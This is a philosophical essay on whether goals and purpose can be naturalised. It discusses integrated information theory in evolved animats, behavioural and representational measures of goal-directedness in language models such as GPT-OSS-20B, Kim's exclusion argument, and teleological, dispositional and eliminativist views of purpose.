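*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) argues that goals depend on what a system is rather than what it does. Its animats were simulated creatures on a 16-by-36 grid where blocks fell one at a time. They had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Each had a network of up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, all simple on-off switches. The networks started with no connections and evolved through random mutation and selection for catching and avoiding the right blocks.

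Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake. In six of the 13, the connections formed loops, so some elements influenced each other. In the other seven, signals ran only one way, from the sensors to the motors. "It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes both kinds perfectly, so the intentional stance gives no reason to treat them differently.

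Albantakis does treat them differently, because of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), is roughly the amount of information in the parts' effects on one another that would be lost if the system were divided where the loss is smallest. In a one-way network, at least one part is unaffected by the rest, so Φ is zero. Albantakis calls such a network a "cascade of switches", and any boundary around it is arbitrary. In the looped animat she discusses, two hidden elements constrain each other, so Φ is positive and the two elements form a single thing with its own boundary.

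If Albantakis is right, the agent's boundary does not depend on an observer, as Samengo thought it did. But the boundary, surprisingly, leaves out the sensors and motors, so the only part of the animat that could have a goal is a pair of switches. Albantakis doesn't claim that this pair has one. She treats integration as necessary for having goals, and thinks real goals would require a far more complex system.

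She accepts that a one-way network with enough elements could in principle do any task, and the main objection starts from this point. Given a looped network and a fixed number of steps, an engineer could make a new copy of the elements for each step and pass the signals forward from copy to copy. The new network would behave exactly like the old one, but its Φ would be zero. Critics of the theory call this the unfolding argument and conclude that no behaviour, including what people say about their own experiences, could show that Φ matters.

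Albantakis could reply that behaviour was never supposed to reveal what a system is. That is consistent, but she would then need another reason to think that goals require integration. The most promising is that a one-way network of fixed size loses all trace of an event after a certain number of steps, so it cannot keep track of a goal indefinitely. More integrated animats also evolved when the task required more memory. This suggests that loops are an efficient way to build something that pursues a goal for a long time, but not that one-way networks have no goals.

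### Measuring a language model

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure of goal-directedness. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Guessing at random gives each move a probability of ½, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. The best prediction that assumes the mouse is pursuing the cheese has an average logarithm of −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to the cheese. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because the score depends on how far the behaviour is from chance, not on whether the mouse reaches the cheese.

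A system may also do badly because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared how well eight language models stacked blocks with how well they could have, judging by their performance on simpler parts of the task. Most did worse than they could have, often because they measured the blocks fewer times than they did when measuring was the whole task.

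In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside a model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

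The model also handled subgoals well, succeeding every time it needed a key to open a door on the way. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

To find out why the model made mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The resulting maps were blurred, with about 70 per cent of squares correct. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on these maps, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They conclude that many of the mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

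This is suggestive, but the real grid matched about 87 per cent of the model's moves, more than the maps did. The researchers think this may be because they reduced each blurred location to a single square. A wrong move can also fit a mistaken map by luck, since there are only four possible moves and often two of them lead towards the goal. When the researchers altered the activity of single layers at the points where they had read the maps, the model's moves didn't change. Albantakis had warned, in her discussion of brains, that information a researcher can extract from a system is not necessarily information the system uses.

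Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measurements are not objective, because they show only how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the researcher has to decide which of these to test. They also doubt that goals can be found inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that examined the networks' weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. This is evidence against reading goals from weights alone, but Arghal and colleagues examined a model's activity while it carried out a task.

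Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the researcher chooses which goal to test, but the result doesn't depend on what the researcher thinks. If GPT-OSS-20B's only goal were to reach the goal square, it should have had no reason to detour for a useless key. If it valued keys highly, it should have picked up the key in far more than 17 per cent of runs. A goal that gave keys a small value would probably predict its moves better than either. Researchers can compare goals this way, but only those they think to test.

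## Whether a goal explains anything that physics leaves out

We can use a goal to predict what a system does even if the goal doesn't explain it. If we suppose that GPT-OSS-20B slightly values keys, we may be able to predict its detours, but the circuits running the model produce every move. The same question applies to the torpedo, a simpler case, because physical causes account for each of its turns.

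### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument about minds that also applies to goals. For the torpedo, it runs as follows:

1. Each of the torpedo's movements has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Having the goal of hitting the ship is not identical with that physical cause.
3. Movements do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So having the goal does not cause the torpedo's movements.

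If two gunmen happen to shoot a man at the same instant, his death has two sufficient causes. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if every movement of every animal also had two sufficient causes. Anyone who accepts the conclusion can still say that the torpedo has a goal, but the goal would accompany the torpedo's movements without causing them, as a shadow accompanies a runner.

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, quotes Kim's version of the claim about physical causes, that "no physical event has a cause outside the physical domain". The evidence for this claim is good. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* points out that believing in vital forces was sensible until biochemistry and molecular biology developed between about 1860 and 1960. Since then, biologists have explained many biological processes without finding a force that acts only in living things.

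The same paper warns that the word "physical" can be broadened to cover new kinds of cause. If physicists had discovered a force that appeared only in systems of many particles, they would have measured it and probably called it physical. To avoid making the claim true by definition, one can restrict "physical" to the kinds of cause that also operate in lifeless matter. Chance does not leave anything for the goal to explain either. Where physics gives only probabilities, a defender of the argument can say that physical causes fix them.

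### Is the goal the physical state?

The simplest reply is that having the goal is itself the physical cause. If a thermostat's goal lies in the position of its dial, then the goal affects the heater because the dial does. Torpedoes with different circuits can share the goal of hitting a ship, so that goal can't be the same thing as one kind of circuit. But in any particular torpedo, having the goal could still be the present state of its circuits. Likewise, being locked is one arrangement of parts in a padlock with a key and another in a combination lock.

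This makes the goal a cause, but the fact that the state is a goal may not explain why it produces the turn. Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. The glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of her words, and it would still have broken if they had meant something else. Likewise, the torpedo's circuits may move the rudder because of their voltages, whatever their goal.

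How serious this problem is depends on what having a goal is. If it depends on history, as most versions of teleosemantics hold, a torpedo that came together by chance could have the same voltages and make the same turns as an ordinary one without having a goal, so the goal would make no difference to the turn. If having a goal depends only on how the parts work together now, any torpedo whose parts worked together in the same way would have the same goal, so no such duplicate is possible.

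### Causes as what makes a difference

Other replies question what "cause" means in the argument. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* endorses Christian List and Peter Menzies's proposal that a cause should be specific enough to produce its effect but no more specific. In the paper's example, a matador's crimson cape enrages a bull. If the cape had not been crimson, it might well have been another shade of red, which would still have enraged the bull, so the cause was the cape's redness rather than its exact shade.

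Suppose the voltage at some point in the torpedo's homing circuit is 3.1 volts. The torpedo would still have turned at 3.2 volts, but it would have gone straight on if its homing had been off. On this view, it turned because it was homing in on the ship's noise, not because its circuits were in one exact state. List and Menzies conclude that in such cases the exact physical state is not a cause at all, even though it was enough to make the torpedo turn. They treat a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened, whereas the exclusion argument treats it as something that is enough for the effect.

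Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober test for causes by intervention. To find out whether homing affects the turn, an engineer switches the homing off, holds fixed anything that affects both the homing and the turn, and sees whether the torpedo still turns. Someone persuaded by Kim might want her to hold the circuits fixed as well. Shapiro and Sober would reply that this makes no sense. The state of the circuits guarantees that the torpedo is homing, so nobody can switch off the homing without changing the circuits.

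Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, think this counts against the test. If a higher-level state never changes apart from its physical base, an intervention cannot show whether the state is a cause or only another description of the base. In their example, nobody can change an EEG, a recording of electrical activity that summarises the firing of many neurons, without changing the firing.

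An engineer can partly answer this objection by varying the physical details. She could disable the homing by cutting a wire, removing the sensor or altering the software. If each of these changes prevents the turn, and many others that leave the homing intact do not, then the turn depends on the homing and not on one particular wire. This doesn't show that the homing adds its own push to that of the circuits, but the difference-making view doesn't include that claim.

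Ohmura and colleagues want a higher level with laws of its own. In their model, states such as beliefs and desires select which relation a feedback system will bring about, and the quantities the system controls do not determine the sequence of selections. A rough example is a torpedo with a switch between following noise and following heat. The torpedo's speed and heading do not determine the position of the switch. But the switch is also physical, so once a description of the physical base includes it, nothing in the example is independent of the base. A model like this may explain how one part of an agent governs another, but it does not make the agent an additional cause.

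### One path and many

Let θ be the angle, in degrees, between the torpedo's heading and the direction of a distant ship. Suppose that the steering gear changes this angle at the rate

dθ/dt = −0.5θ

with time in seconds. After t seconds, a starting angle of θ₀ has shrunk to θ₀ × e^(−0.5t).

| Starting angle | After 5 seconds | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 7.4° | 0.6° |
| 20° | 1.6° | 0.1° |
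| −60° | −4.9° | −0.4° |

A physicist can explain the path of a torpedo that started at a heading of 90 degrees by listing the forces on it at each moment. That list covers only the one path, so it leaves out that the torpedo would also have ended up pointing at the ship if it had started at 20 degrees or at −60. Its goal of hitting the ship explains why many other starting headings would also have ended in a hit.

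But the equation also covers all of these starting points, without including a goal. Physics includes laws as well as particular paths, so the goal has not yet explained anything that physics as a whole leaves out. The advantage of the goal is that it applies to systems with no equation in common. Fulda points out that a cheetah and an amoeba both chase prey, though the cheetah runs its prey down and tears it apart, while the amoeba follows chemicals and engulfs its prey.

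Sober has argued that a derivation with a separate case for each mechanism would still explain what they all do, however many cases it needed. This seems right, though perhaps nobody could follow the derivation. Some general notions also belong in science because they appear in general truths. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* gives the example of fitness, which depends on very different traits in a cockroach and a daffodil but is central to the theory of natural selection. Goals could belong in science for the same reason. One possible general truth about them is that an agent stops using a means when the end loses its value, which holds for people and, until the action becomes a habit, for rats.

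### What set the mechanism up

In a 1988 book, Dretske argued that goals and physical causes often explain different things. Suppose someone wires a bomb to a car's ignition, and the next morning the driver turns the key. Turning the key is the *triggering cause* of the explosion. The wiring is a *structuring cause*, because it explains why turning the key sets off a bomb instead of starting the engine.

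When a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the sight of the lever triggers a brain state that makes the rat press. The brain state has this effect because earlier presses brought food. Dretske defines the rat's behaviour as the whole process in which an inner state produces the paw's movement, rather than the movement alone. Neurons and muscles explain the movement, while the food the rat learned to get explains why this inner state produces it, so the two explanations do not compete.

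The changes in the rat's brain had sufficient physical causes, and the arrival of the food was one of them. Dretske therefore does not need anything non-physical to have shaped the brain, even if someone applies the exclusion argument to the learning as well. A more serious problem is that his explanation concerns the past. An accidental copy of the rat, like Swampman, would behave just as the original does, so the goal makes no further difference to what the rat does today.

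The account also leaves out some behaviour that seems purposeful. Engineers set up the torpedo's steering, so their goals explain it, not the torpedo's. Dretske limited the account to learned behaviour. He thought that natural selection explains why a population consists of bacteria with a certain mechanism, but not why a particular bacterium has it, which is explained by the genes it inherited.

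### Whether goals need open alternatives

Determinism may also seem to leave goals with nothing to explain. Babcock and McShea connect this worry with the idea of trying. A lion that always caught the gazelle would not need to try. Goals therefore seem to require that events could turn out otherwise, which determinism seems to rule out.

They answer that freedom is always freedom from something in particular. The helium atoms in a balloon drift around a room with it, but the balloon's movement does not determine where each atom goes inside it. The atoms are free with respect to the balloon even if every collision follows deterministic laws. In their field theory, anything that moves independently of a field is likewise free with respect to that field. A torpedo moves independently in this way when it snags on kelp, or when an ocean current, which is a second field, carries it off course.

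The source of freedom can also be internal. The nutrient gradient lengthens some of a bacterium's runs, but the cell's own machinery causes the tumbles between them. Babcock and McShea compare this with compatibilism, the view that people act freely when their actions come from themselves, even if earlier events made them who they are. They also borrow Dennett's distinction between determining and controlling. The sun turns a sunflower according to deterministic laws but does not control the flower, which a passing animal can push aside.

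Opponents of compatibilism will object, as Babcock and McShea expect, that this changes the meaning of "free". But goals do not depend on whether the objection is right, since deterministic laws allow for both success and failure.

Their further claim that goals require freedom is less convincing. By their definition, a torpedo that runs straight at its ship without ever deviating is not free, yet it is just as directed at the ship as one that snags on kelp. Its directedness depends on whether it would correct a deviation, even if it never makes one. Their own example of a self-driving car supports this. The car has no sensors or satellite guidance, only complete instructions for driving between a thousand starting points and a thousand destinations. If a pothole knocked it sideways, it would carry on with the same turns and miss its destination. If the car lacks a goal, that is because it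 cannot correct itself.

### Goals that require their means

Some philosophers accept that goals are not causes and deny that this makes them idle. Fulda, following the philosopher Denis Walsh, holds that mechanisms produce their effects, while goals require their means. A cheetah turns left after a gazelle because a left turn is what catching the gazelle requires at that moment. This explanation depends on two conditional claims:

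- If catching the gazelle had required a right turn, the cheetah would have turned right.
- If the cheetah had had a different goal, it would have done what that goal required.

An experimenter can test such claims by changing the circumstances while keeping the goal the same, or the reverse. In Fulda's view, causes explain why a turn occurred at all, and the goal explains why it was left rather than right. The goal also provides a standard by which a turn can be a mistake. The exclusion argument concerns only causes, so it would not count against this view.

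A requirement does not make anything happen, though. Catching the gazelle may require a speed that the cheetah cannot reach. The explanation must therefore also say that the cheetah tends to do what its goal requires, and its eyes, brain and muscles explain why it does. Fulda objects that a causal explanation of a bacterium's path doesn't account for the different path it would have taken in other conditions. This is true if the explanation covers only one path, but an explanation of how the receptors control the motors covers the other paths too, as the torpedo's equation does.

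We can also use the bacterium to test the two kinds of explanation against each other. It swims towards chemicals that trigger its receptors but don't nourish it, which we can predict from the mechanism but not from the goal of getting food. Fulda's conditionals hold only other things being equal, so he can treat this as an exception, but we need the mechanism to know which exceptions to expect.

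Donald Davidson raised another difficulty in 1963. A person can have a goal and do what it requires, but act for a different reason. Suppose the woman who catches a bus to work also likes to chat with a friend who takes it. On a working day she has both reasons to catch it, but she might catch it only for the job. Davidson argued that the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to act. A defender of the non-causal view can appeal to conditionals again. If she would have caught the bus without her friend on board but not without a job to go to, she caught it for the job. This gives the right answer in most cases, but the conditionals seem to be true because of how her brain works.

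### Laws that mention goals

A stronger defence of purpose holds that goals appear in the basic laws of nature. Charles Taylor (not the Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper on feedback) described in a 1964 book what this would mean for animals. It would be a basic law of their behaviour that an action occurs whenever the situation makes it necessary for a goal. Such a law would not refer to a future event or a hidden force, because whether the goal requires a left turn, for example, is a fact about the present situation that an observer can check before the animal moves. Taylor thought that only research could show whether behaviour follows laws of this kind or is explained by deeper laws without goals.

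The physiologist Denis Noble objected to Taylor in 1967 that any situation in which an animal must turn to reach its goal can also be described without mentioning goals, such as "the prey is on the left". Scientists could therefore always state a rival law that does not mention goals. Taylor's defenders can answer that these descriptions may have nothing in common except that the goal requires the same action in all of them.

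Findings about the inner workings of animals count against Taylor. The displaced desert ant ran in the direction indicated by the record in its nervous system, not the direction that would have taken it home. One could amend the law so that the ant does what its goal requires *according to its record*. But then the behaviour depends on an inner state that neuroscientists may be able to explain without mentioning a goal.

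John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan asked in 2006 what teleological causation would be in physics. Their example, which Kodaj describes, is a rock that seeks the centre of the Earth. If the rock always took the quickest available route, it would swerve around a bucket in its way, but real rocks fall in. They therefore proposed a more modest rule, under which the rock at every moment continues along a path that, for some period afterwards, takes it towards its goal faster than any alternative would. A rock following this rule falls into the bucket, because going around it would mean moving sideways for a while.

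Kodaj objects that the rule can pick out the wrong goal. He imagines a Moon Stone, which jumps 99.9 per cent of its remaining distance to the Moon every five seconds and, once within a kilometre, jumps the rest of the way. Between jumps it falls towards the Earth, following the rule exactly. Starting from the ground, it reaches the Moon in three jumps. If it has a goal, that goal is surely to reach the Moon, but by the rule its goal is the centre of the Earth until it lands.

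It is also hard to see what makes the modest rule teleological, since a rock could follow it by responding to a downward pull at each moment. Nobody has seen a rock swerve around buckets, but one that did would be good evidence for irreducible purpose, because it would give up speed now to arrive sooner, with no sensor or brain to explain how.

Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel) applied a similar idea to the history of the universe in a 2012 book. He doubted that physics and natural selection made life, consciousness and reason likely enough to appear. He suggested that further laws, with no designer behind them, might favour steps towards such outcomes. If the ordinary laws leave several futures open, these further laws could make some more probable than others.

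Quantum mechanics, the theory usually cited as leaving more than one future possible, already assigns probabilities to those futures. A bias towards life would change those probabilities, so experiments could in principle detect it, but none has. Sober replied to Nagel that something can be remarkable without having been likely. If so, explaining the appearance of life may not require a law that favoured it. Even if Nagel is right, his laws would help explain why bacteria exist but not why a particular bacterium is swimming towards food.

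### Powers that point to an end

Tugby finds irreducible purpose in the powers of things. On his view, having a certain mass means having powers to attract other bodies and to resist acceleration. He rejects the view that properties such as mass do nothing in themselves and that separate laws of nature determine how things behave. He also holds that every power is a power *for* something. Salt, for example, has the power to dissolve even if nobody ever puts it in water.

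Tugby draws on the philosopher Nick Kroll, who holds that a power is a state directed at an end. Activating the power either brings about the end at once or starts a process directed at it, which would reach the end if it were not interrupted. This fits the torpedo that sank, which had the power to reach ships and began to use it before a flat battery interrupted the process. The power also makes it true that the torpedo would have hit the ship in other conditions. Tugby complains that reductive accounts leave such truths unexplained.

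Tugby suggests that all powers, including an electron's power to repel other electrons, are directed at ends, but that only the plastic and persistent powers of complex systems are directed at goals. Kodaj objects to calling the electron's power teleological, because the electron does not repel anything for the sake of repelling it, and there are no better or worse ways for it to do so. If he is right, purpose requires plasticity and persistence. These seem to come from the way a system's parts work together, which a reductionist can accept. An engineer can also explain how a sensor, a motor and a rudder give the torpedo its power to reach ships, so this power does not seem irreducible, even if the powers of electrons are.

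The idea of an interruption is also a problem. A flat battery stops the torpedo's run, but any long enough run ends that way. We count it as an interruption because we already think the torpedo was heading for the ship. Kroll can accept this, since he treats being directed at an end as basic and does not try to define it. But his account then cannot help anyone who doubts whether a process, such as the marble's motion in the bowl, is directed at an end.

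### Doing without goals

Other philosophers would give up goals altogether. In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that beliefs and desires belong to an old theory of behaviour that has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks and explains little about sleep, learning or mental illness. He expected neuroscience to replace this theory, as chemistry replaced the theory that burning things release phlogiston. Alex Rosenberg went further in a 2011 book, arguing that physics rules out purposes everywhere, including in human minds. He also pointed out that it is hard to say what a brain state represents. If no physical fact determines whether a frog's brain state is about flies or dark specks, and human brains are no different in kind, then perhaps no thought is about anything.

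A common objection is that this view refutes itself, because anyone who argues for it is trying to persuade people. Churchland compared this objection to that of a believer in vital spirit who says that anyone without it would be dead, so a person who denies that it exists cannot mean what he says. The believer assumes the theory in dispute, and the objection likewise assumes that nobody can argue without having goals. This reply is fair, but the eliminativist still has to explain what arguing is.

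A stronger objection to eliminativism is that claims about goals make successful predictions. Phlogiston theory had trouble explaining simple facts, such as why metals gain weight when they burn. But the claim that a rat was pressing a lever for food correctly predicted that it would press less after becoming averse to the food. An eliminativist can describe this result without the word "goal", by saying that the pressing depends on how earlier meals affected the rat, but that description keeps the facts that make it reasonable to say the rat was after the food. The failure to find a future cause or a special force would be a reason to deny that goals exist if a goal had to be one of these. But if having a goal can be a matter of how a system is organised, the failure is only a reason to give up that theory of goals.

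### What it would take to succeed

Philosophers also disagree about what it would take to naturalise purpose. Fulda proposes two tests for a successful account. It must place goal-directed systems among physical causes by describing what makes them work without mentioning goals. It must also show that we cannot explain what these systems do without referring to goals.

Fulda argues that the self-maintenance account passes only the test of location. It describes the physical organisation of living things in detail, but turns goal-based explanations into causal explanations of how an organism keeps itself going. It also fits small goals poorly, because an animal can fail to catch an insect without ceasing to exist. Walsh's account defines goals by how an organism responds to the opportunities and obstacles around it. Fulda thinks this makes goals indispensable, but the account treats the body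 as a black box.

Fulda proposes combining the two accounts, using Walsh's to define agency and the self-maintenance account to identify the physical organisation that produces it. He compares agency with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk contain different molecules, but models of fluids apply viscosity to all of them without describing the molecules. Physicists can then ask separately what produces it. Oxygen is different, because an atom is oxygen by virtue of having eight protons. Fulda thinks that defenders of the self-maintenance account wrongly treat agency like oxygen.

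Comparing goals to viscosity gives Fulda's argument less support than it needs. Viscosity is an ordinary cause that slows a spoon moving through honey. For simple gases, physicists can calculate it from collisions between molecules. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* argues more generally that the behaviour of a whole can be new and robust and still follow from a theory of its parts. If goals are like viscosity, they may be both causal and reducible.

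In *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, Nahas and Sachs doubt that one set of tests suits everyone. Some biologists want a notion of purpose that fills gaps in evolutionary theory, for example about how organisms adjust their own development to their surroundings. They need something they can measure, and a simplified or even false model may serve them well. Philosophers trying to find a place for mind and value in nature need an account that is true, whether or not biologists can use it. A notion can therefore be indispensable to a science without describing anything real. This conflicts with Fulda's view that we have a reason to believe in what a notion describes if our best explanations cannot do without it.

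Samuel Cusimano and Beckett Sterner objected that whether a candle flame counts as self-maintaining, and so as having a purpose, may depend on which features a researcher chooses to describe. Nahas and Sachs reply that this need not trouble someone using the self-maintenance account to model how the body regulates blood sugar, though it matters to someone asking what purpose is. They also criticise defenders of field theory for inferring from a useful measure of goal-directedness that organisms and artefacts have goals in the same sense. They compare this to concluding from a Mercator map that Greenland is as large as Africa.

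A biologist predicting where bacteria will swim can therefore ignore the exclusion argument. But separating the two projects does not settle the dispute between Tugby and Rosenberg over whether purposes are part of the world.
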